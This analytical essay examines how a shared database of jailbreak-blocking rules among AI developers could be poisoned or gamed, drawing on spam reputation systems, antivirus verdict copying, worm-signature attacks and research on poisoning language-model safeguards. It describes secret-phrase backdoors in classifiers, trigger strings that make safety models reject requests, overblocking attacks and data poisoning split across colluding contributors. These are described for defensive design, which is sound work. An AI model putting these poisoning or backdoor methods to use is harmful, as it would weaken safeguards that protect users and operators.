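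Apache SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, disabled Razor by default for a while because the service was not free for everyone. Cloudmark lifted that restriction in March 2006. In November 2017 the security company Proofpoint agreed to buy Cloudmark for $110 million, according to PYMNTS's *Proofpoint news and trends*. Proofpoint markets Cloudmark's email protection to internet providers, but it is unclear how much of the original trust system survives in it. Cloudmark has presumably kept attackers under control to stay in business this long, but that may be due to its other filters as much as to TeS.

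### A thousand accounts against one verdict

Suppose a spammer registers 1,000 accounts and uses them to report a campaign as "not spam." Such reports could cancel spam reports in TeS, though they can't in Zheleva and colleagues' system. Suppose also that each side's trust scores are added up and the larger total wins. If fifty honest reporters with an average trust of 0.95 have called the campaign spam, their total is 47.5. The new accounts each have a trust of zero, so their total is zero and the campaign stays blocked.

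The spammer therefore has to earn trust first by correctly reporting other people's spam. At α = 0.1, each account needs 22 rewards to reach 0.9, so the whole group needs 22,000. The email provider's data contained about 800 signatures a day that were clearly spam. If only the first reporter of each signature gets a reward, the spammer needs four weeks even if they win every reward, and about nine months if they win a tenth of them. Scarce rewards defend against a large group better than the 22-day wait does, but they also hold back honest newcomers.

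A spammer can gain reputation by sending spam and being the first to report it. Zheleva and colleagues therefore suggest rewarding early reporters chosen at random instead of always rewarding the first.

Once all the accounts have reached 0.9, they outvote the honest reporters by 900 to 47.5. The campaign gets through, and the fifty honest reporters may lose trust for disagreeing with the new consensus. To prevent this, about 950 honest reporters would have to see and report the same campaign. If they do, each of the spammer's accounts drops to 0.09 and has to rebuild its trust. The system therefore needs honest reporters to hold most of the trust among the people who respond to each message, which is harder to guarantee than an honest majority of all users.

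Zheleva and colleagues simulated less disciplined attackers. Of 1,000 users, 15% were malicious and sent half of all reports. They reported spam correctly 30% of the time and falsely called it harmless 70% of the time.

| Reward α | Penalty β | Malicious share of trusted reporters | Share of honest users who became trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0% | 78% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2% | 99% |
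| 0.5 | 0.9 | 8% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 14% | 100% |

The two settings that kept every attacker out of the group of trusted reporters also kept out 17% and 22% of the honest users. Attackers who always reported correctly became trusted even under the strictest settings, but they made up less than 20% of trusted reporters, roughly their share of all accounts. Zheleva and colleagues conclude that the system may not work for a provider whose users are mostly malicious.

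Trusted attackers can also do damage by not voting. Suppose a rule needs approval from 30% of trusted contributors. With 20 contributors, six must approve it. An attacker who adds 20 trusted accounts that never vote raises that number to 12, and honest contributors have no reason to complain about those accounts.

### Copying, guessing and easy cases

Agreement with trusted reporters is weak evidence of good judgment if people can see the verdict before they vote. Hughes (2002) pointed out on Razor's mailing list that a short program could look up each incoming message, report it if Razor already listed it as spam, and revoke it otherwise. He expected the program to earn a high rating while adding no information. An address subscribed to many mailing lists and known to many spammers would supply it with thousands of different messages a day.

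Oates proposed hiding the verdict until 1,000 people had voted. This would prevent voters from copying it but make the filter react more slowly. Jehan (2002) estimated that about 20,000 people would receive the message before 1,000 had voted, because half of the recipients would be asleep and only about one in ten of the others would read their mail at once. Oates thought that even 30 votes might be enough, which by Jehan's reasoning would expose about 600 people. For a jailbreak that produces instructions for a nerve agent, even a short delay could be unacceptable. The operator could instead hide only the votes and provisionally block the prompt.

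Rewarding early reports also discourages copying, because a copier has to wait for a verdict and may miss the reward. But it encourages guessing. In Zheleva and colleagues' system, wrongly reporting a legitimate message as spam doesn't lower the reporter's trust, so a program that instantly reports everything could collect rewards without penalty. They consider this a minor problem for personal mail, since an attacker rarely receives the same private messages as the victim, but mailing lists are vulnerable. A rule database with this flaw would favor contributors who vote to block everything. To avoid this, it would also have to penalize false positives, which requires testing rules on harmless traffic.

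A patient attacker can earn trust without copying or guessing, because most spam is easy to recognize. In a rule database, the attacker could confirm a hundred well-known jailbreaks and then vote against the rule for a new and dangerous one. The operator could give more credit for difficult cases, but the consensus is most likely to be wrong on those. Under the strict settings above, if a fully trusted reporter correctly says a message is harmless and the majority wrongly calls it spam, the reporter's trust falls from 1 to 0.1. The reporter then needs 21 rewards to get back to 0.9, while the people who were wrong keep their influence.

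### Who can confirm a jailbreak

Spam suits this kind of scoring because many people see nearly the same message. The email provider received about 1.5 million spam reports a day for roughly 6,800 signatures, or about 220 reports each. Most reporters didn't know one another, and nearly all wanted a clean inbox. Many people can also notice a mistake, since thousands of subscribers may miss a wrongly filtered newsletter and be able to find it in their spam folders.

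The person who sees a jailbreak work is usually the one who wrote it, and doesn't want to report it. The company running the model may notice it in its logs, but other companies might never receive the same prompt. Suppose 12 AI developers share a database that lists a rule only after at least three of them have encountered the jailbreak. If each independently has a 50% chance of encountering it, the rule gets listed 98% of the time, but if the chance is 5%, this falls to 2%. A system like TeS would therefore work best on jailbreaks that people post publicly and copy widely, and developers are most likely to find those without help.

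Recognizing a jailbreak can also take expertise. O'Donnell and Prakash note that far more people can recognize spam than can recognize a virus. Their antivirus system avoided this problem because infected attachments often came with messages that looked like spam, so users could report the messages without understanding the code. Some jailbreaks are just as easy to spot, such as a role-play that ends in a request for a drug recipe. But a request for help with a laboratory procedure may look ordinary to anyone who isn't a chemist.

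Cloudmark also used honeypots (decoy addresses that attract spam) and treated them as very active reporters. An AI developer could run a decoy chatbot in the same way. It would probably collect jailbreaks already in circulation, since someone with a valuable private one has little reason to try it on an unknown service.

However, other developers can confirm a single company's report by rerunning the jailbreak, as 0DIN's staff do, without waiting for it to turn up in their own traffic. This works less well if the jailbreak exploits a weakness in one company's model and fails on all the others. The company that found it would then have to give outsiders access to the affected model or ask its competitors to trust its report.

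## Antivirus firms that copied each other's detections

Antivirus companies have long had to decide whether to check a competitor's report or trust it. The main problems were that they copied one another's verdicts and that a false verdict could hurt a rival. Fake identities were a smaller problem because the companies knew who their competitors were.

### How VirusTotal shared files and verdicts

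VirusTotal is a website where anyone can upload a suspicious file and see which antivirus engines flag it. The Spanish security company Hispasec opened it to the public in 2004, and Google now owns it. Antivirus companies supply the engines and receive new malware samples in return.

*Large scale malware collection*, by Canto, Dacier and colleagues, describes how VirusTotal shared files with antivirus companies in 2008, when the site ran 36 engines. VirusTotal normally sent a company every file that its own engine had missed and at least one other engine had flagged. Some companies asked only for files flagged by a certain number of engines, or by all of a chosen few. Others received as many as 10,000 files a day.

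Nobody could examine that many files by hand, and each one arrived with a competitor's verdict that it was malicious. Product tests gave companies another reason to copy. According to *On the way to better testing*, a post on Kaspersky Lab's research site Securelist, magazines ordered tests with hundreds of thousands of files. Testers could verify only some of them and classified the rest by their source and other scanners' results. A company could therefore lose marks for correctly letting through a harmless file that its competitors had flagged.

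### Tests with harmless files

In 2009 a German computer magazine created a harmless file and asked Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company, to add a false detection for it. The magazine then uploaded the file to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners were flagging it.

Kaspersky Lab repeated the test on a larger scale and presented the results to journalists in Moscow in January 2010. It created 20 harmless files, added false detections for ten of them and uploaded all 20 several times over the next few days. After ten days, up to 14 other companies were flagging the ten marked files. Kaspersky Lab said that it wanted to expose cheap tests rather than its competitors, and admitted that other vendors' verdicts had sometimes caused errors in its own product too.

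Not all of the "up to 14" companies copied all ten verdicts. In WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), researchers at the competitor ESET pointed out that several companies had flagged only one or two of the files, and that one had merely called them suspicious. Some engines may also have flagged the files independently, using rules of thumb that react to unusual programs. Results for the ten unmarked files could have shown how often this happened, but Kaspersky Lab's post does not give any.

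Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, ran a similar test without adding a false detection. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that it had sent a testing laboratory two slightly modified clean files and said they were harmless. The laboratory reported that seven products flagged them, and a week later half of all antivirus products did. Dr.Web never flagged the files, so the first seven products can't have copied it and probably made their own mistakes. The spread over the following week looks like copying, but the only evidence is Sharov's recollection of the test more than three years later.

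### What matching verdicts are worth

Copying matters because people treat agreement as confirmation. Suppose one file in a thousand is malicious, and each engine flags 80% of malicious files and 1% of clean ones. If one engine flags a file, the chance that it is malicious is about 7%. If three engines flag it independently, the chance is 99.8%. But if the second and third engines copied the first, the chance is still about 7%, and more copies would not raise it.

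A company can't protect itself just by waiting for more verdicts, because they may all come from one mistake. Suppose one vendor wrongly flags a file and three others copy any verdict they see. A fifth company that waits for four vendors to agree will then flag the file too. If four more companies use the same threshold, they will also flag it, and so will a company that requires eight verdicts.

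Partial copying also makes a crowd worth much less than its size suggests. If the errors of any two vendors have a correlation of ρ, averaging n equally accurate vendors reduces random error only as much as averaging

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, ten vendors are worth 1.8 independent vendors, and seventy are worth just under two.

Still, sharing is meant to allow some copying. Kurt Wismer, a reader who commented on the Krebs article, objected that if every company rechecked every verdict, they would duplicate work instead of dividing it. Another reader put the number of new samples at more than 100,000 a day, too many for any one company to analyze. But a company can skip most of the analysis and still test each new detection against files known to be clean. That test would have caught many of the most damaging mistakes.

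### The doctored files of 2012 and 2013

On 6 March 2013, somebody fed hundreds of doctored files into Microsoft's automated systems. The next day, the company's antivirus software began to flag a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a small utility program as malware. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) reports that this affected hundreds of thousands of customers and that Microsoft fixed it within eight hours.

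*Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, a set of conference slides by the Microsoft researchers Batchelder and Jia (2013), describes how an attacker got antivirus products to flag clean software. The attacker took a clean program, inserted fragments of the patterns that antivirus engines search for, and uploaded the result to VirusTotal through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Engines recognized the fragments and flagged the file. Many companies then passed the file on and added their own detections. Microsoft's system also wrote a detection, but based it on a clean part of the file, so it matched the genuine program too. One of Microsoft's partners copied a detection and blocked clean software as a result.

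Microsoft counted about 300 such files between 6 March and 12 April. From the end of April it received about 2,000 more, which were junk files that seemed designed to find weaknesses in its detections. Two doctored files reached the August test set of AV-Test, an independent laboratory, through sources that it trusted. An antivirus company that rightly ignored them risked a lower score.

Other companies had similar experiences. Kaspersky Lab's co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, writes in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources* (2015) that in November 2012 its products wrongly flagged the Steam games client and software from Mail.ru and QQ. For months, the company had been receiving copies of these programs with malicious code added. The false positives began when the real developers released updates that looked much like the doctored copies in its database. AVG's former chief technology officer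 recalled about four waves of bad samples a year for four years, ending in early 2013. Avast found doctored network drivers in many language versions.

VirusTotal knew which companies supplied its engines, but it accepted files from anyone. The attacker could therefore get false verdicts from real antivirus companies without posing as one. A rule database would have the same weakness if it checked the identity of everyone who votes on rules but accepted anonymous jailbreak samples as evidence.

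### What former employees alleged

In August 2015 Reuters reported that two former Kaspersky Lab employees, speaking anonymously, had accused the company of tricking competitors' antivirus software into flagging good files in order to harm those competitors. According to the story, republished by iTnews as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, they alleged a secret campaign that ran on and off for more than ten years and peaked between 2009 and 2013. They said that researchers spent weeks or months studying competitors' engines to learn how to cause the false detections, then sent doctored files anonymously to VirusTotal. They said the targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast. They also alleged that Eugene Kaspersky ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller companies that he thought were copying his software.

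Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied ever running a secret campaign to trick competitors into false positives. It described the 2010 test as a one-time experiment with useless files that could not have disrupted anyone's computer, and pointed out that it had published the results and given the files to journalists. It also said it had itself been a victim of the 2012 attack.

A second story, Reuters' *Kaspersky allegedly threatened to 'rub out' rival, email claims* (2015), described 2009 emails in which Eugene Kaspersky appeared to urge staff to use false positives against AVG. Kaspersky Lab replied that the emails might not be genuine, and Reuters acknowledged that the emails did not confirm that anyone had attacked AVG. The story also quoted an anonymous Chinese expert who said that Kaspersky Lab had faked some of its own detections in China years earlier, so that a competitor that copied them would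 cause problems on its customers' computers.

Microsoft described the doctored files almost two years before the accusations, which is good evidence that somebody made them, but it is still unclear who did. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky Lab to the printer incident, and Microsoft's Dennis Batchelder had told his staff not to look for the culprit. Antivirus companies discussed the attacks at a private meeting in Berlin in October 2013. By Eugene Kaspersky's account, some participants suspected another antivirus company, and others suspected a malware author who was learning how to avoid detection. An Avast executive thought that malware writers were having fun at the industry's expense. Sharov, whose company is a competitor, was not convinced that Kaspersky Lab had attacked anyone.

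Even the experiment that Kaspersky Lab admitted to shows that a contributor's past accuracy reveals little about its purpose in making a particular submission. The company was widely respected for its research and had 400 million users, so almost any reputation system based on past accuracy would have trusted it. Yet it submitted ten verdicts that it knew to be false, for what it considered a good reason.

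Competitors also have a motive to misuse that trust, since a false positive drives customers away from the company that blocks them. In a rule database, an AI developer could submit a rule that blocks ordinary requests that are common among a rival's customers but rare among its own. Requiring contributors to run their own rules first would deter less targeted attacks, but it would do little to deter this one because the developer would lose few of its own customers.

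### What VirusTotal and the vendors changed

Microsoft's automated system stopped giving a file "credit" just because other vendors had detected it. Microsoft also began to look for doctored clean files and to require that shared samples come with a statement of their origin. This would make it harder to pass off an invented sample as one found in the wild, though a supplier could still lie.

In February 2015, VirusTotal (2015) introduced a list of known clean files, supplied by large software developers. If an engine flags a listed file, VirusTotal notifies the vendor and leaves the detection out of the total shown to users. It also tags the listed files it sends to antivirus companies, so that they can ignore the mistaken verdicts instead of copying them. In its first week, using only Microsoft's files, the project led to the correction of more than 6,000 false positives. A later service,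 VirusTotal Monitor, scans developers' software daily without passing the files on to antivirus companies, according to VirusTotal's overview.

These lists work because a genuine printer installer is a fixed file that its developer can vouch for. Harmless prompts have no owner to vouch for them, and users write new ones all the time. A rule database could keep only a sample of them, and an attacker who knew the sample could write a rule that blocks everything else.

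VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* (2016) then limited access to other vendors' results to companies whose own engines appear on the public site. New engines need certification or independent reviews from testers who follow the standards of AMTSO, an industry body. VirusTotal also reminded vendors not to copy detections without checking them. AMTSO's *Recommendations when including detection technologies in multi-scanner services* (2016) added that the certifying test should not use the scanning service's own samples, since an engine could pass such a test by copying. The participation rule mainly stops companies from taking results without contributing. It doesn't prevent copying, but it makes it easier to detect, because researchers can see which engine changed its verdict first.

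Testers also penalized false positives more heavily. AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test September 2025* (2025) lowers a product's score if it flags more than ten files in a clean set. An earlier edition, *False Alarm Test September 2017* (2017), excluded false positives that came mainly from vendors, which made it harder for one company to embarrass another by supplying files it knew the other would flag.

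### How far vendors still follow one another

Copying continued after the new rules. For *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues had 65 engines scan 14,423 new files every day for about a year in 2018 and 2019. Sixteen of the engines fell into five groups whose members behaved almost identically. In the largest group, which had six engines, pairs of engines gave nearly the same sequence of verdicts on about 98% of the files, on average. Some engines also tended to change their verdicts within days of others. Yet 50 of the 115 research papers that Zhu and colleagues surveyed counted a file as malicious if a single engine flagged it.

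*Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (Joyce, Raff and Nicholas, 2022) uses 25 million VirusTotal reports from 2006 to 2016 to estimate that direct links between engines, such as copying, licensing and common ownership, accounted for about 60% of the agreement between them. The share grew over the decade, possibly because companies were exchanging more information. Two engines can also agree because both are right, so the estimate doesn't mean that vendors copied 60% of their verdicts. The links changed quickly, so Joyce and colleagues recommend adjusting each engine's weight over time.

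*ClarAVy* (2025), a tool that combines antivirus verdicts to name malware families, takes a simpler approach and counts related products as one vote when they give the same answer. A rule database could do this for companies that share an owner, a supplier or an underlying AI model. But the operator has to know about the relationship, so this method would miss a company that quietly copies its competitors. To find such companies, the operator could borrow Kaspersky Lab's method by showing members a few rules it knows to be bad, keeping those rules out of live use, and checking which members confirm them.

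Engines that work differently are less likely to repeat one another's mistakes, but they may rarely agree. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compared three scanners that use different methods to check add-on skills for AI agents. One of them, VirusTotal, is good at finding malware in bundled code. Of the 35,600 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 82% were flagged by only one and about 1% by all three. A rule database that required agreement between scanners this different would discard most of their warnings, including correct ones that only one method could have produced.

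## Poisoned rules: testing the contribution instead of the contributor

A rule database could test each rule and ignore who sent it. Testing the ten files that Kaspersky Lab falsely flagged, for example, would have shown they were harmless, whatever the company's reputation. The database would then not need an honest majority of contributors, and fake accounts could not vote a bad rule through. But this only works if the tests catch bad rules, which can be hard, as researchers who built automatic defenses against computer worms found in 2006.

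### Signatures learned from an attacker's samples

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next through a software flaw, often too fast for people to respond. Several research groups therefore built systems that automatically captured copies of a worm, compared them and wrote a signature to block it. One of them, Polygraph, looked for fragments that appeared in every captured copy and blocked any message that contained them all. A worm can scramble most of its code, but it has to keep the few bytes that exploit the flaw, so those bytes should end up in the signature.

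Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) showed in *Paragraph* how an attacker could defeat Polygraph, their own system for generating worm signatures. The attacker adds 400 meaningless fragments to every copy of a worm. Polygraph can't distinguish them from the bytes that matter, so its signature requires all 400. The attacker then leaves one fragment out of new copies, which no longer match the signature. When Polygraph captures one of these copies, it removes that fragment from the signature, and the attacker leaves out another. The signatures stay useless until Polygraph has captured about 400 such copies.

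Newsome and colleagues calculated the effect for a worm that could infect a million computers while Polygraph monitored 1,000 internet addresses. Without the extra fragments, Polygraph needed five copies, and the worm infected 4,990 computers. With them, it infected 330,000, even assuming every new signature reached everyone instantly. A simpler version of the attack puts a random selection of the fragments in each copy, so the worm's author doesn't have to keep track of the signatures. This version infected 305,000.

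All the samples in these attacks were real worms with correct labels, so more careful labeling would not have helped. A contributor could do the same to a database that derives its rules from submitted jailbreaks. The staff would rerun the jailbreak and confirm that it works, but the resulting rule would depend on decorative phrases that the next attacker leaves out. Newsome and colleagues recommend analyzing which parts of a sample cause the harm. The staff could try this by deleting one sentence of the jailbreak at a time and rerunning it. The result would be less clear than for a worm, because a worm needs certain exact bytes to exploit a software flaw, while an attacker can reword almost any part of a jailbreak.

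The same paper describes an attack that makes the defense block harmless traffic. Polygraph's second method scored each fragment by how much more often it appeared in worms than in ordinary traffic, and blocked messages with a high total score. The worm's author chooses ten fragments that occur together in one kind of ordinary message and puts three of them in each copy of the worm. The ordinary messages contain all ten, so they can score higher than the worm. The operator then has to block those messages or let the worm through, and capturing more copies of the worm doesn't help. Spammers could do the same with the vocabulary of job offers, so that a filter trained on their spam would also block real offers.

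### Bad rules that pass a test

Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, coined the term "allergy attack" for attacks that trick a defense into blocking normal traffic. They demonstrated one on Autograph, a system that collected messages from any computer that had made many failed connection attempts and turned the most common pieces into signatures. The attacker's computers first make enough failed connection attempts to look suspicious, then send pieces of ordinary requests for a web page. Autograph then generates a signature that blocks the page.

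Two attacking computers were enough in the experiments, which used recorded traffic. The attack worked in at least eight of ten attempts at every setting where the pieces were long enough, even after Chung and Mok had put the targeted requests on Autograph's list of content it must not block. Many of the signatures would have blocked every web request from Internet Explorer, then the dominant browser. (The doctored files that somebody fed to antivirus companies in 2012 and 2013 exploited the same weakness.)

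An obvious remedy is to test each new signature on stored samples of normal traffic and reject any that match too much of it. Chung and Mok (2007), in *Advanced Allergy Attacks*, found two ways around this test. One is to target traffic that doesn't exist yet. CNN put the date in the address of each article, so a signature containing tomorrow's date matched almost nothing in the stored traffic. When the stored traffic was a week old, seven such signatures gave a visitor to CNN's site a 25% to 30% chance of hitting a blocked page. In a rule database, a contributor could submit a rule that blocks the name of a product a rival will launch next month.

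The other way is to submit many signatures that each do little harm. Some systems accepted any signature that matched less than 1% of normal traffic. At that limit, 100 signatures for CNN's less popular pages gave a visitor about a 60% chance of hitting a blocked page. For Google, 256 signatures blocked everyone. Each signature matched one possible value of the first two characters of an identification code that Google stored in users' browsers, so each matched less than half a percent of users.

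A stricter limit helps. At 0.01%, more than 1,000 signatures against CNN would have affected less than 2% of visits. But a stricter limit also makes it easier to get a good signature rejected, because the attacker needs to plant fewer harmless imitations of the coming attack in the stored traffic. Some designers had proposed using traffic about a month old, so that the attacker would have to plant these messages long in advance, but older traffic makes the attack on future dates more powerful.

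### Training a defense on a few jailbreaks

Newer defenses learn from examples too, and can generalize much further. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether an AI developer could block a whole type of jailbreak after seeing it once. For each of six types, they took one example and had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations in the same style but with different harmful requests. They then trained a classifier on the imitations and on harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations.

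The jailbreaks' success rate fell more than 240-fold on new attacks of the same types, and more than 15-fold on variants that the classifier had not seen, such as requests in Morse code instead of a simpler cipher. Without the imitations, 12% of attacks still succeeded on average, compared with about 1.3% with them. Keyword patterns written by a language model also worked well on the original types but lost more of their effect on the variants.

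The trained classifier refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before. However, both the test prompts and the harmless training prompts came from WildChat, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may have partly adapted to that collection. The false-positive rate could be higher on another service's traffic. The protected models, including GPT-4o, are also long out of date. 0DIN still takes a similar approach with its SusFactor classifier.

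None of the examples in this experiment came from a saboteur. Imitations of a saboteur's example would copy it as faithfully as they would an honest one, including irrelevant features of its style. Suppose a working jailbreak contains a phrase written mostly by users of one coding tool. If the phrase appears in a thousand imitations and in none of the harmless training prompts, the classifier may learn to treat it as a sign of misuse. This works the same way as the job-offer attack, and one submission might be enough. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know the method may learn to exploit it, and leave this to further research.

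Language-model safeguards can be made to overblock. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, trained a ChatGPT model on 20 examples that paired harmless requests with refusals, and the model then refused 78% of harmless requests. In another version of the attack, the model learns to refuse only when the prompt contains an ordinary phrase, such as "follow the instructions". Twenty bad examples among thousands of good ones would presumably do less damage, but an attacker might submit more than 20.

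The same researchers found strings of about 30 characters that made Meta's safeguard model Llama Guard 3 reject more than 97% of the requests containing them. The attacker needs no access to the training data but has to get the string into other people's prompts, for example by tampering with a template their software uses.

A bad keyword rule is much easier to find and remove than a bad training example. If a rule blocks every prompt containing the word "insulin", a reviewer can see that it will affect people with diabetes, and the operator can delete it. A poisoned training example may be a genuine jailbreak with the right label, so it looks fine on its own. Its effect depends on the other examples and is spread over the classifier's parameters, so the operator has to test the trained classifier to find the problem, then retrain to fix it.

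### How many harmless prompts a test needs

A rule with a false-positive rate of 0.1% sounds accurate, but it blocks a million harmless requests in a billion. A test therefore has to detect very low rates. If a rule wrongly flags a share p of harmless prompts, the chance that it flags none of n randomly chosen ones is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The highest rate that is still plausible after a test without hits, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

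$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A clean result on 3,000 prompts therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 0.1%. Lowering that bound to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 prompts, and even that rate means up to 10,000 wrongly blocked requests in a billion. If the rule flags one harmless prompt during the test, the operator needs about 474,000 prompts for the same bound, and if it flags two, about 630,000.

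The prompts must also come from many people. If 3,000 users each wrote 100 similar prompts, we may learn little more from them than from 3,000 independent prompts. If the prompts come from real traffic, some will be misuse. At the earlier rate of 100 attempts per million, 300,000 prompts contain about 30 attempts, so somebody has to read the flagged prompts and count only the harmless ones as false positives.

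Testing rules one at a time doesn't stop an attacker who submits many. Suppose an attacker submits 1,000 rules that each block one in 300,000 harmless requests, with no overlap between them. Each rule has a 37% chance of passing a test on 300,000 harmless prompts without blocking any, so about 370 rules pass. Together they block 0.12% of harmless traffic, or 1.2 million requests in a billion.

The operator can catch this by running the whole list on a fresh sample of the same size. The old sample won't work because every rule on the list scored zero on it. The fresh sample would produce about 370 hits. Removing the rules responsible would cut the combined rate to about 0.05%, and another round would bring it below 0.02%.

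Estimating how much misuse a rule misses is harder. If a rule catches all 300 variants of a jailbreak in a test, the same formula puts its miss rate below 1%, but only for variants like those tested. Attackers keep rewording a jailbreak until they find a version that the rule misses, whereas harmless users don't choose their prompts to differ from the test sample.

### Trial runs, hidden tests and expiry dates

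The most realistic test is to run the rule on live traffic, where it flags prompts but doesn't block them. A service with a million prompts a day would see 300,000 in about seven hours, while one with 10,000 a day would need a month. A trial of at least a week also covers people who use the service only at work or only on weekends.

A jailbreak keeps working while the rule against it is being tested. If the jailbreak is dangerous enough, the operator could block first and test afterwards, at the risk of some false positives in the meantime. An attacker could also sabotage the trial of a good rule by sending harmless prompts that match it, much like the planted traffic that Chung and Mok describe. Counting the long-standing accounts a rule affects, instead of the prompts, would make this harder.

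The operator should keep counting each rule's hits after the trial, because a poisoned rule aimed at next month's product launch won't flag anything until then. A sudden rise in hits could come from such a rule or from thousands of people copying a new jailbreak from a forum, so a person should look at the flagged prompts before switching the rule off.

Testing rules on stored prompts takes fewer resources than testing them on live traffic, and every rule can be given the same test. But the prompts have to stay secret so that nobody can tailor a rule to them, and even a pass or fail result reveals something about them. For example, a contributor can find out whether the test set mentions insulin by submitting a rule that blocks the word and seeing whether it passes. Someone with a thousand accounts can submit a thousand such rules, so the operator would again need identity checks or deposits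 to limit submissions. Regularly replacing some of the prompts would make the results less useful to someone probing the test set.

Expiry dates stop old rules from piling up. A database that accepts 20 rules a day has 7,300 after a year, but only 1,800 if each lapses after 90 days. The operator could renew a rule if it still catches misuse and passes a test on recent traffic. Attackers may try old jailbreaks again once the rules have lapsed, so it would make sense to keep expired rules running silently and reactivate any that start catching misuse. For a trained classifier, letting an example expire means retraining without it.

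### Rare triggers and split contributions

Random testing is least likely to catch a rule that harms a small, targeted group. Suppose a rule blocks one harmless request in ten million, all of them from customers of one medical software company. A test on 300,000 random prompts has a 3% chance of including any of these requests. On a service with a billion requests a day, the rule would block about 100 a day, which could be serious for the software company even though it is negligible for the service.

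If the rule is readable, the operator can design tests for it, for example by having a language model write a thousand harmless prompts that contain its keywords. This quickly shows whom the rule would affect, though it doesn't measure the false-positive rate. With a trained classifier, the operator doesn't know which words to try. The worst case is a classifier that learned to let through any request containing a secret phrase. Ordinary users never write the phrase, so no sample of their prompts will reveal this behavior.

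The operator could instead look for the contribution that caused the problem by retraining the classifier without each contributor's submissions in turn and comparing each version with the original on the same prompts. With 200 contributors, this takes 200 extra training runs, which may be practical for a small classifier. But the comparison only detects changes that affect the results on the test prompts, so it doesn't solve the problem of the secret phrase.

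Contributions that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that training data with little or no effect on its own can implant hidden behavior in a model when combined with clean data. Colluding contributors could therefore split a poisoned set into parts that each pass when tested alone. Testing every pair from 200 contributors would take 19,900 training runs.

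Removing one contributor's data from the full set would disable an attack that needs all its parts, which might reveal the attack. But if the attacker has spread spare copies of each part over several accounts, the attack still works after one account is removed. The operator would have to remove all of the attacker's accounts at once, so it would need to know which accounts belong together.

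## AI developers as contributors: the Frontier Model Forum and the Fable 5 report

A database can avoid most problems with fake accounts by admitting only a few companies that know one another. The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that large AI developers support, runs a pool of this kind. Its members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about AI risks. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI take part.

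### What the members share

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the agreement lets members share information about flaws in AI models, including jailbreaks and poisoned training data. It also covers information about attackers and their methods, and about dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons.

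The agreement allows nine uses of this information, all for safety or security. They include improving safeguards, detecting misuse, testing models and training them to close known safety gaps. A member could train a classifier on a competitor's jailbreaks but could not use those jailbreaks to advertise its own model. Other members would find it hard to check how the data is used, because training happens inside the company that received it.

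The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, an update from February 2026, reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could have harmless or harmful purposes. In May it added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements". It has not published how many jailbreaks the members shared, how many rules they built from them or how often those rules were wrong, so we don't know how much good the sharing does.

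An outside test suggests that members differ widely in how well they protect their models. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, measured what it would cost to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 could each be jailbroken for under $300. Google had belonged to the agreement for 16 months by then. Membership therefore didn't bring every model up to the same standard, though Gemini might have done even worse without it.

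The Forum's descriptions of the agreement don't mention votes or contributor scores. Six companies can probably manage without them, because each can judge what it receives and decide what to use. The Forum plans to admit other AI developers and distribute more safety tools, and may then need a way to decide whose contributions to pass on.

### Six companies, fewer independent votes

Closed membership establishes who the contributors are, but it doesn't make them honest. Kaspersky Lab was a well-known company when it submitted ten detections it knew were false.

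If the six members had to agree on a common list by exchanging messages, they could tolerate one dishonest member under the Byzantine bound. They would need a seventh member to tolerate two. If the Forum's staff counted the votes, the six could tolerate two dishonest members, because the other four would still be a majority. Both results assume that the six companies are separate parties.

Several of these companies own stakes in others. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and court filings put Google's stake in Anthropic at 14% in early 2025. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and a month later it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. The percentages have probably changed, since both AI companies have raised more money, but the sums at stake have grown. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's value at roughly $1 trillion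 in July 2026, so each 1% was worth about $10 billion.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also connected to Anthropic through their cloud businesses. All three offer Fable 5 to their cloud customers, so they earn money when people use the model and lose some when they can't.

Suppose Amazon and Google always side with Anthropic, and Microsoft with OpenAI. The six companies then form three groups, with Meta on its own. Under the Byzantine bound, three parties are too few to tolerate one dishonest party. If the staff counted one vote per company, Anthropic and its two investors would have half the votes and could block any decision. If Microsoft's investment in Anthropic led Microsoft and OpenAI to vote with Anthropic too, only Meta would remain independent.

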